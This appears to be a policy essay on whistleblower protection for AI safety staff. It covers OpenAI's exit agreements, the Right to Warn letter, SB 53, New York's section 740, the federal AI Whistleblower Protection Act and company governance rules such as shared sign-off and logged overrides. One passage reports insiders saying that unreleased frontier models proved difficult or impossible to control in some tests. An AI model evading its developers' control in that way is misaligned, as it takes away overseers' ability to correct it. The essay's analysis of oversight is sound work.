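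Piper's article appeared on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provision. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove he was lying.

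OpenAI then sent former employees a memo confirming that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides. Five people have publicly confirmed their release, and many others may have been released but had no reason to announce it.

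OpenAI may well be right that it never took anyone's equity. That is only partly reassuring, because the threat of losing equity can keep former employees quiet even if the company never acts on it.

The memo did not end the confidentiality agreements that employees signed on joining. Kokotajlo said he was "still not completely free to speak" because of his agreement. A former evaluator in the same position could call the company reckless but might be unable to describe the test result that convinced her, which would leave outsiders without the evidence they need to judge her opinion.

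Anthropic had put similar clauses in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June and had never tied them to vested equity. He said that people who had signed one were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns. If the clauses were never tied to equity, an employee who refused to sign risked losing severance pay but not shares she already owned, which is much less coercive. But companies often offer severance to people they have dismissed, who may have more to criticise than those who left happily.

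That same month, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. *The Washington Post* reported their allegation that staff needed the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. If true, this was more serious than a ban on public criticism, because a regulator can examine confidential evidence that a journalist may never see. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

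The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. A list of those requests and the company's answers would show whether OpenAI had blocked any, but it would not include employees who read the agreement and decided not to ask.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

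On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names. Of the five who still worked at one of the two companies, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed openly. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Fear of retaliation could explain their anonymity, though they may simply have disliked publicity.

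The first of the signatories' four demands was that AI companies stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to stop using them, but their decisions don't bind other developers. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed whether AI companies had made clear that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0.

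The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened about two months earlier. A company hotline could meet part of this demand but does not by itself bring in a regulator or an independent expert.

Another demand, a culture of open criticism, is difficult to measure. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow AI development, and Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly that September. But the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say their former colleagues are afraid to speak.

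Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published that October, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI warns that the policy's protections may be voluntary and not legally binding. Allowing employees to publish confidential information is a much bigger concession than allowing them to contact an agency, because rivals can read whatever they publish.

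OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it was "proud of our track record" on safety and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google did not respond to requests for comment. The technology newsletter Platformer was sceptical, and its article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mainly criticised the group for giving few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in *The New York Times*, and the only claim outsiders could check, was about Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in Bing. Microsoft denied it at first but later confirmed part of it.

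Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That should make readers cautious about treating vagueness as evidence for or against a serious breach, since an agreement can hide a breach but can also give someone with no evidence an excuse for being vague.

Signing the letter does not seem to have ruined the careers of the named signatories. Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, runs a research nonprofit. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. But six of the seven had already left the company they were criticising, and people with good prospects risk the least by signing such a letter.

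### What anonymous reporting can establish

Employees who stay can speak to journalists anonymously. Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

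Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither reply contradicts the claim that many employees are worried.

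They worried about the models and the executives' priorities, not about being punished for raising objections. Their anonymity is only weak evidence that they feared retaliation for enforcing safety rules, because companies commonly forbid staff to discuss confidential work with reporters. Even someone who felt free to object internally would have reason to withhold her name.

Two dozen sources show that the fear exists and that people at both companies are arguing about it. They can't show what share of employees feel the same way, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter and some of the sources worked at neither company. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources saw the alarming tests themselves, which matters because twenty people repeating one colleague's account of a test are much weaker evidence than twenty who each saw a different failure.

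Anonymous claims are more useful when outsiders can check them. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects 16 cases, over most of a year ending in February 2026, in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. In one, from April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Dated test reports could confirm or refute both claims. In another, a leaked 200-page Meta document permitted chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. Once a document is known to be genuine, the leaker's motives matter much less. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate the cases.

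Retaliation is particularly hard to prove anonymously. On a small safety team, the details of an employee's objection and punishment would probably be enough for her manager to identify her.

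## What the law protects, and where safety staff fall outside it

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer may dismiss them for any reason that no law or contract forbids. A company that dismisses an evaluator for reporting a skipped test has therefore broken the law only if a statute treats her report as a protected disclosure, one for which the employer may not punish her. Whether a statute does so can depend on her job, how she worded the report and who received it.

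A whistleblower law must specify whom it protects, what they may report and to whom, what they must prove to win a retaliation case, and what they receive if they win. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, is a typical example. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who shows that the report contributed to her punishment can get her job back, with lost pay. But the Act does not protect an evaluator for telling her manager that a model is dangerous, because a danger to the public is not a fraud on investors unless the company has also misled them.

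Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Private-sector employees generally have protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. Few laws forbid anyone to train or release a dangerous model, so AI safety warnings often don't qualify for protection.

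### When reporting is part of the job

Duty speech is a report that someone makes as part of their regular job. Nearly everything an internal enforcer writes is duty speech, and some courts have protected it less than a report from a colleague who noticed the same problem by chance.

The best-known ruling is *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because a sworn statement behind a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He said his supervisors then reassigned him, transferred him and denied him a promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against him five to four, holding that government employees have no free-speech protection for statements they make as part of their official duties. Writing such memos was one of Ceballos's duties. A dissenting justice objected that the rule gave employees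 a reason to speak in public before telling their superiors.

The constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, so *Garcetti* does not apply to private AI companies. But private employers have won cases on similar reasoning, known as the manager rule. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director lost her job after warning her company that it might be breaking overtime law. A federal appeals court held that the law did not protect her because monitoring pay was her job. To gain protection, she would have had to step outside that role and take a position against the company.

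The rule has some logic, since a personnel director may raise possible breaches every week, and if each memo were a protected disclosure, she could contest almost any later discipline as retaliation. But the rule also gives an enforcer a reason to be more hostile than she needs to be. An evaluator who quietly tells her manager about a skipped test would have less protection than one who threatens to sue over it.

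Other courts and agencies have refused to follow the manager rule. A federal appeals court rejected it for discrimination complaints in *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015). The Labor Department's review board decided in 2010 that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports that are part of an employee's duties.

Quality-control inspectors at nuclear plants are probably the closest precedent for AI evaluators. In 1984 two federal appeals courts disagreed about inspectors who had reported defects only to their employers. One held that the law protected them, and the other that it protected only people who had reported to the government. Congress settled the matter in 1992 by explicitly protecting internal reports.

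The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees, but courts had excluded reports made as part of an employee's job until Congress restored protection for them in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. The 2012 act added an extra burden of proof for these reports, which Congress narrowed in 2017 to employees whose principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. Other federal employees can often link retaliation to their report by showing that a manager knew of the report and acted soon afterwards. Investigators must show that the manager acted in reprisal for the report, which is harder because it concerns the manager's motive. A federal safety evaluator could easily be classed as an investigator under this rule.

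The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes a similar distinction when it pays for information. A whistleblower whose tip leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, but compliance and internal audit staff generally don't qualify. The main exceptions are when they reasonably believe a report is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, when they believe the company is obstructing an investigation, or when 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally. The waiting period gives the company time to fix the problem and discourages auditors from holding back findings to collect an award. It affects only the award, so an auditor who reports to the SEC on the first day is still protected against retaliation.

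### What the employee has to prove

The contributing-factor test requires an employee to show only that her report more likely than not played some part in the punishment. The employer can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

Suppose a jury is sure that an evaluator's report played some part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. Under the stricter test that federal courts apply to retaliation for discrimination complaints, she must prove that she would have kept her job if she had said nothing, so she loses. Under the contributing-factor test, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A 60% chance almost certainly doesn't meet that standard, so she wins.

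*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) concerned an employee much like an internal enforcer. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and regulations required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that trading desk leaders were pressing him to make his reports more favourable. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, saying it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove UBS intended to retaliate.

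The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Sarbanes-Oxley required Murray to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that his employer was hostile towards him. A manager can dismiss an evaluator because her reports annoy an important customer without bearing her any ill will.

In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The court thought this allowed jurors to find for Murray even if his report had not actually contributed to the decision. It ordered a new trial, 13 years after UBS dismissed him.

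### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the beginning of 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it expressly protects certain AI whistleblowers and requires some companies to set up anonymous reporting channels. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as harm from a model that its developer can no longer control. This reverses the usual duty-speech problem, because an evaluator who finds a faked result is covered because of her job, while a product engineer who finds the same result is not. If a court excluded duty speech from SB 53, the law would protect almost no reports.

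California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, and it expressly covers reports that are part of the employee's job. It doesn't cover reports about dangers that are legal.

SB 53 protects two kinds of report. The first is about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high, but they leave out the second kind, a report that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an evaluator can report a breach of the framework without showing that anyone was in danger.

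New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws in California and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, so New York employees rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. In 2022 the state broadened section 740 to protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and reports that employees make as part of their job. Section 740 is probably the best American law for an evaluator worried about a legal but dangerous release, though most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California.

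The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors' staff, volunteers and job applicants. It also protects going to the press in some cases, such as when an official report has produced no action within three months or the danger to the public is imminent. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds. But member states write their own versions of these rules, and an evaluator dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use them.

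| | California's SB 53 | New York's section 740 | EU directive, for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Anyone who learned of the breach through work |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Breaches of the AI Act |
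| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | A supervisor or public body | The employer, an authority and sometimes the public |
| What they must prove | The report was a contributing factor | The employer acted because of the report | They reported and then suffered harm |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees, besides ordinary damages | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages | Set by each member state |

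### The federal bill, clause by clause

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create the first federal protection written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it as S.1792 in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and the House version is H.R.3460. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but propose many amendments in an analysis also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which AIWI published in July 2026.

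The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. The 2025 text already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues suggest that a later version added them.

Gitau and colleagues object that SB 53 leaves out many third-party evaluators. A researcher at an evaluation organisation doesn't work for the developer, which may not be paying her or her organisation. If the developer cuts off her access in retaliation, she has no claim against it. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. The gap is becoming more important because the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In September, California also passed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and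 registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Certification doesn't make an evaluator the developer's employee, so it doesn't bring her under SB 53.

**What they may report.** The bill protects reports of three things:

1. a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
2. a breach of federal law connected with AI;
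3. a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The third item is the most important for safety staff. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff know are weak, and publicly misdescribes the test results. It is unclear whether the company's conduct breaks any law, so an employee who told the government might have no protection today.

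Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. The Whistleblower Protection Act has protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" for decades without that phrase. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They overstate the burden somewhat, because the bill also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the conduct is a violation, even if she is wrong. But she might still have to show why a reasonable person would have thought the response inadequate, and she may not know what executives were doing about the danger. The phrase also makes early warnings riskier, because an evaluator who reports a danger on the day she finds it has given nobody time to respond.

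The bill does not cover breaches of a company's own rules. Luskin argues in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it should, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example. The omission is serious for internal enforcers, who spend most of their time applying those rules. Gitau and colleagues propose adding breaches of state AI laws, which would partly fill the gap because California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

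The bill would protect employees who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups. Gitau and colleagues propose also protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

The list of prohibited retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment and blacklisting, and the ban continues after the employee leaves. The list does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose treating a company's withdrawal of visa sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation, and letting the employee stay in the country and work while her complaint is pending.

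The bill borrows its standard of proof, the contributing-factor test, from a law for aviation workers. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows at least three years for the court action, but the aviation procedure gives employees only 90 days to file the initial complaint. Unless Congress specifies otherwise, the 90-day limit probably applies, so an employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer could lose her claim.

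An employee who wins a retaliation claim would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts may not count unvested equity as back pay. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, so a company with revenue of $5 billion could pay up to $50 million for each.

No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into private arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold think this would solve the problem raised by OpenAI's exit agreements. Sayidali and colleagues are less satisfied, because an employee who doesn't know that a clause is unenforceable may obey it. The SEC has a stronger rule that makes imposing a silencing agreement a violation in itself, and one case under it ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already forbids developers from adopting contracts that prevent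 the reports it protects.

Neither the bill nor AIWI's proposed amendments mention duty speech. The bill's wording closely follows Sarbanes-Oxley, which the Labor Department's board has read to protect reports made as part of the job, so evaluators would have a good argument that their reports are protected. But a company could still ask a court to apply the manager rule. New York dealt with this by protecting reports "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties", and Congress could copy that phrase.

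### Where the bill stands

S.1792 has seven Senate sponsors, but BillTrack50 lists no action since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether the final text will include the amendment. If neither version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next Congress.

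The larger AI bills in Congress have not consistently included whistleblower protections. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in June, included them, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, the same two members introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. This version set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents but left out the whistleblower section, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute. An employee could use the channel but would have no new protection if her employer found out.

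The July version would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. That could have indirectly weakened SB 53's whistleblower protection, because an employee can't report a breach of rules that no longer apply. The danger has receded because, according to Hashim and colleagues, neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would override stronger state laws. They compare the three bills on testing, licensing and liability but mention no protection for employees.

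Even supporters of regulation have not always made whistleblower protection a priority. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups said it deserved attention but left it out of their minimum demands. Narrower bills might help some employees. In October three House members introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). On 30 November the House postponed a separate whistleblower bill for contractors' employees, according to *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

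### The case against broad protection

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor without punishment, but they argue that S.1792 avoids this by limiting who may receive a report about a danger. The limit protects secrets from competitors better than from spies, because an employee can take a report to any member of Congress, and congressional offices may be poorly equipped to guard the design of a frontier model. A secure government channel would reduce this risk. A 2016 law already lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but not to report a danger that is legal.

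Employees may also make reports in bad faith. Someone who expects to lose his job can send his manager an alarming email and later call the dismissal retaliation. As its main safeguard, the bill requires that he reasonably believe what he reports and that the danger be specific. This should exclude invented claims, but it is less useful against an employee who finds a real but minor breach and waits to report it until doing so helps him. The company should still want to know about that breach.

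The strongest objection to protecting safety staff is that it makes bad evaluators harder to discipline. Suppose an evaluator regularly misreads test results and has just reported another supposed breach. If the company dismisses him, it may have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report, and a manager who avoided writing critical reviews will not have that evidence. Some managers would keep him, which is bad for safety as well as for the company.

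Better records would solve much of this. The Labor Department also finds in favour of very few employees, though some companies may settle weak claims just to end them.

The objection is stronger against one of AIWI's proposals. Gitau and colleagues would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, as California does for some other claims. That is reasonable for most employees, but the presumption would cover an evaluator who objects regularly for as long as she held the job. Congress could avoid this by starting the 90 days only when she reports that someone has broken a rule or ignored a danger, not when she files a routine test result.

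Bullock and Arnold also argue that the bill costs honest companies very little, because it requires no tests, licences or paperwork and a company can comply by not retaliating. They are right about the direct cost. Defending a lawful dismissal also costs money, but most of that cost falls on companies that can't explain their decisions.

### One dismissal under two laws

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has promised in its published framework to run a cyber test before its staff use a new model. An evaluator discovers that a team skipped the test, and she emails her manager about it. Three weeks later the company fires her, saying she is hard to work with.

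SB 53 covers her situation well. Her job is to assess critical safety risks, her manager has authority over her, and failing to follow the framework breaks the law. Her main difficulty would be the framework's wording. If the company wrote only that it "may consider" a cyber test, skipping the test did not breach the framework, and she would have to show that she had reasonable cause to believe it did or that skipping the test created a catastrophic danger. The timing of her dismissal and her manager's knowledge of the email would help to show that the email contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as complaints about her from before the email.

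The federal bill, if enacted, would be less certain to protect her. Skipping a test does not in itself break federal law or let someone steal the model, so she would have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. But the test was meant to find out whether one existed. Her belief that it did would be reasonable if the previous model had come close to a dangerous threshold, but if that model had scored far below it, she might lose even though the company had plainly broken its own promise.

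The result depends on who reports and whom they tell. A contractor doing the same work could use the federal bill but not SB 53. An outside evaluator whose organisation tested the model without payment could use neither. The employee herself could not use either if she had told only a journalist or an organisation such as METR, so neither law would clearly protect the kind of outside contact at issue in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

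Her remedy under the federal bill depends on what "back pay" means. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose the evaluator earns a $280,000 salary and has a $1.12 million equity grant that vests evenly over four years. The company dismisses her after one year, so she loses $840,000 in unvested equity. She is out of work for a year, then finds a job with the same salary but no equity. She wins her case two years after the dismissal.

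Her lost salary is $280,000. Equity worth $560,000 would have vested before the judgment, and another $280,000 later. The table leaves out interest, legal costs and the value of getting her job back.

| | Share price unchanged | Share price tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual loss | $1.12 million | $2.80 million |
| Award if only salary counts | $0.56 million | $0.56 million |
| Award if the court doubles salary and repays equity once | $1.40 million | $3.08 million |
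| Award if the court also doubles equity due before judgment | $1.96 million | $4.76 million |

On the narrowest reading, double back pay returns half of what she lost, or a fifth if the shares have tripled. On the broadest, she receives well over what she lost. The bill's text does not settle which reading is right, and an employee has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled on the question. Gitau and colleagues propose adding equity to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that makes taking back equity unlawful retaliation.

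SB 53 lets an employee ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues, though it does not double any award. If the court put the evaluator back in her job within two months, her equity would start vesting again, and she would lose much less than if she waited two years for a larger award.

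## Company rules that protect enforcers

Company rules can protect an evaluator before she loses her job, while a court can only reinstate her afterwards. These rules can hide which evaluator objected, require a favoured team to ask openly before it skips a test, or stop a manager from removing the person who runs the tests. Any one of these rules is unlikely to be enough on its own, because colleagues can make a job unbearable without dismissing anyone.

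### Shared sign-off against peer pressure

Under shared sign-off, two or more evaluators test a model and issue one joint conclusion, and the launch can't go ahead unless they all sign. This makes it harder for engineers to shun an evaluator for blocking a launch, because there is no obvious person to blame.

The chance that a doubtful model launches depends heavily on how many evaluators must sign off. Suppose each of two evaluators, under pressure, would approve such a model 60% of the time, and they decide independently. If the launch needs both signatures, the model gets through 36% of the time (60% of 60%). If either signature is enough, it gets through 84% of the time, because the launch team can use whichever evaluator will sign. If the second evaluator copies the first, the model gets through 60% of the time, as it would with a single evaluator, but the report looks more trustworthy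 because it has two names on it.

Shared sign-off protects evaluators less when they disagree, since the launch team will want to know who is holding up the launch. Evaluators could write down their conclusions separately, before they talk, and let the head of testing announce only the result, though on a team of three, colleagues will probably still guess who objected. A manager can also get around the rule by choosing two evaluators who rarely object, so the rule works best when a company picks evaluators at random from a larger pool. Peer-intervention training like ABLE tries to change the culture that makes objecting unpleasant, which shared sign-off does not address.

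### Logged overrides against informal exemptions

A logged override is a written waiver, recorded in advance, that names the rule, the person waiving it, the reason and the expiry date. A copy goes automatically to a committee of the board. The chief executive can still take the risk, but not without leaving a record. The rule also makes conversations with famous researchers less awkward for the evaluator, who can ask for a waiver instead of telling them they must wait.

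OpenAI already has part of such a system, because its framework specifies who may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and places those people under a board committee. But leadership may also decide without the group, and those decisions most need a log.

People can keep an override out of a log by claiming that they don't need a waiver. According to Mira Murati, Sam Altman told her that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to bypass the safety board, so there would have been no override to record. A company should therefore also log every decision that a rule does not apply, and who made it.

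A team could also skip the test and hope nobody checks. Software can prevent some of this by blocking access to a model until someone records a completed sign-off or an override. Anyone skipping the test would then have to tamper with the system, which is much harder to pass off as an oversight. But the staff who run the system would come under pressure instead.

Finally, overrides can become routine, as they did at NASA, where engineers signed waivers for years before the Challenger disaster. The committee should count overrides as well as read them. If a company grants 30 overrides in a year and 18 go to a team that launches a fifth of its models, that team has received three times its proportional share. There may be good reasons for this, but someone should ask the team to explain them.

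### Board consent against career harm

Under a consent rule, managers need a board committee's approval before they dismiss, demote or transfer the holder of a protected post, such as the head of safety testing. The committee hears from the post holder without other executives in the room. Much of the benefit comes from deterrence, because managers have a reason to drop a dismissal they would struggle to justify to directors.

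An employer might get round a narrow version of the rule. HBOS said it had made Paul Moore redundant, so a rule covering only dismissal for misconduct would not have helped him. An executive could also leave the head of testing in her post but take away her staff and computing power. To prevent both, the committee would need a say over her pay, budget and duties, and over any plan to abolish the post. Even then, the rule would depend on the directors to enforce it, and they may owe their seats to the chief executive.

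OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could take on this job. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit that oversees the company can use the committee to require it to reduce risks. The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint the commercial company's directors. Since the committee can demand a safeguard, it could reasonably also have a say over who removes the person responsible for testing it.

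A board can't supervise the careers of forty junior evaluators. The protected head could set their pay and assignments, and the committee could see a yearly list of evaluators who left, moved or received a worse appraisal within a year of making a formal objection. The committee would also need the same figures for evaluators who had not objected, to tell whether these outcomes were more common among those who had.

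### Data protection officers and bank risk officers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks whether they handle personal data lawfully. Article 38(3) forbids the employer from telling the officer how to do this work, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

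A data protection officer who loses her job may still struggle to prove that her work was the reason. German law largely removes this problem. If the law requires a company to have an officer, the company can dismiss that person only for just cause, which in practice means a serious reason. The protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the role. In 2018 the manufacturer Leistritz dismissed its officer during a reorganisation, saying that it was outsourcing the work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case in 2022 that Germany could protect officers this strongly, as long as employers could still remove one who was no longer qualified or failed to do the job.

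European regulators surveyed data protection officers and their employers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said that nobody told them how to do their work. But the regulators also found officers with too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. A law against dismissal does little about these problems. The survey can't show what would have happened to the same officers without Article 38(3).

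Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank can't remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the part of the board that supervises management. The head of risk must also be able to go directly to those directors. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with powerful risk officers lost less money, but this supports the rule only indirectly because they measured officers' pay and rank, not how hard the officers were to remove.

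### Nuclear workers and Boeing's safety engineers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects a much wider group of people. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.7 forbids nuclear operators and their contractors from punishing an employee for raising a safety concern with the employer or the commission, or for refusing to take part in an unlawful practice. It also bars agreements that would discourage such reports, but reporting a concern does not protect an employee from discipline for other reasons. The NRC can fine an operator that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its licence.

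The NRC's power over licences matters more than its fines. In 1996 all three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut were out of service, and employees had complained for years of retaliation. The NRC ordered the operator to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent organisation to oversee it. The operator had a strong reason to satisfy the overseers, because an idle reactor costs its owner a great deal every day. The first reactor restarted in 1998. A regulator with power to halt an AI company's training run could apply similar pressure. The NRC's rule against retaliation had not been enough on its own, since it was already in force during the years of complaints at Millstone.

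Boeing's case is even closer to that of an AI evaluator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of aircraft designs and individual planes on its behalf, although Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes later killed 346 people, and in December 2020 Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with employees doing this approval work. Interference includes harassment, threats and assigning an engineer other duties that conflict with the approval work. Supervisors can face civil fines, and the company must investigate reports of interference and send the results to the FAA.

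In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation. The panel also found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a range of safety violations. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the delegated staff to approve a 737 MAX that the staff member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. If the allegation is true, the law did not prevent the pressure, but it let the FAA charge Boeing for it separately from the state of the aircraft. No AI regulator in the United States has an equivalent rule about pressure that stops short of punishment.

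### What AI companies promise

OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* criticises the policy for not clearly separating executives and the legal and personnel departments from the people who handle reports. It also objects that OpenAI does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep its investigations out of court. An employee could take part in an investigation of her own complaint and later be unable to use the results in a lawsuit.

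In November 2026, OpenAI described a requirement to review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Each review should give an evaluator a formal chance to object.

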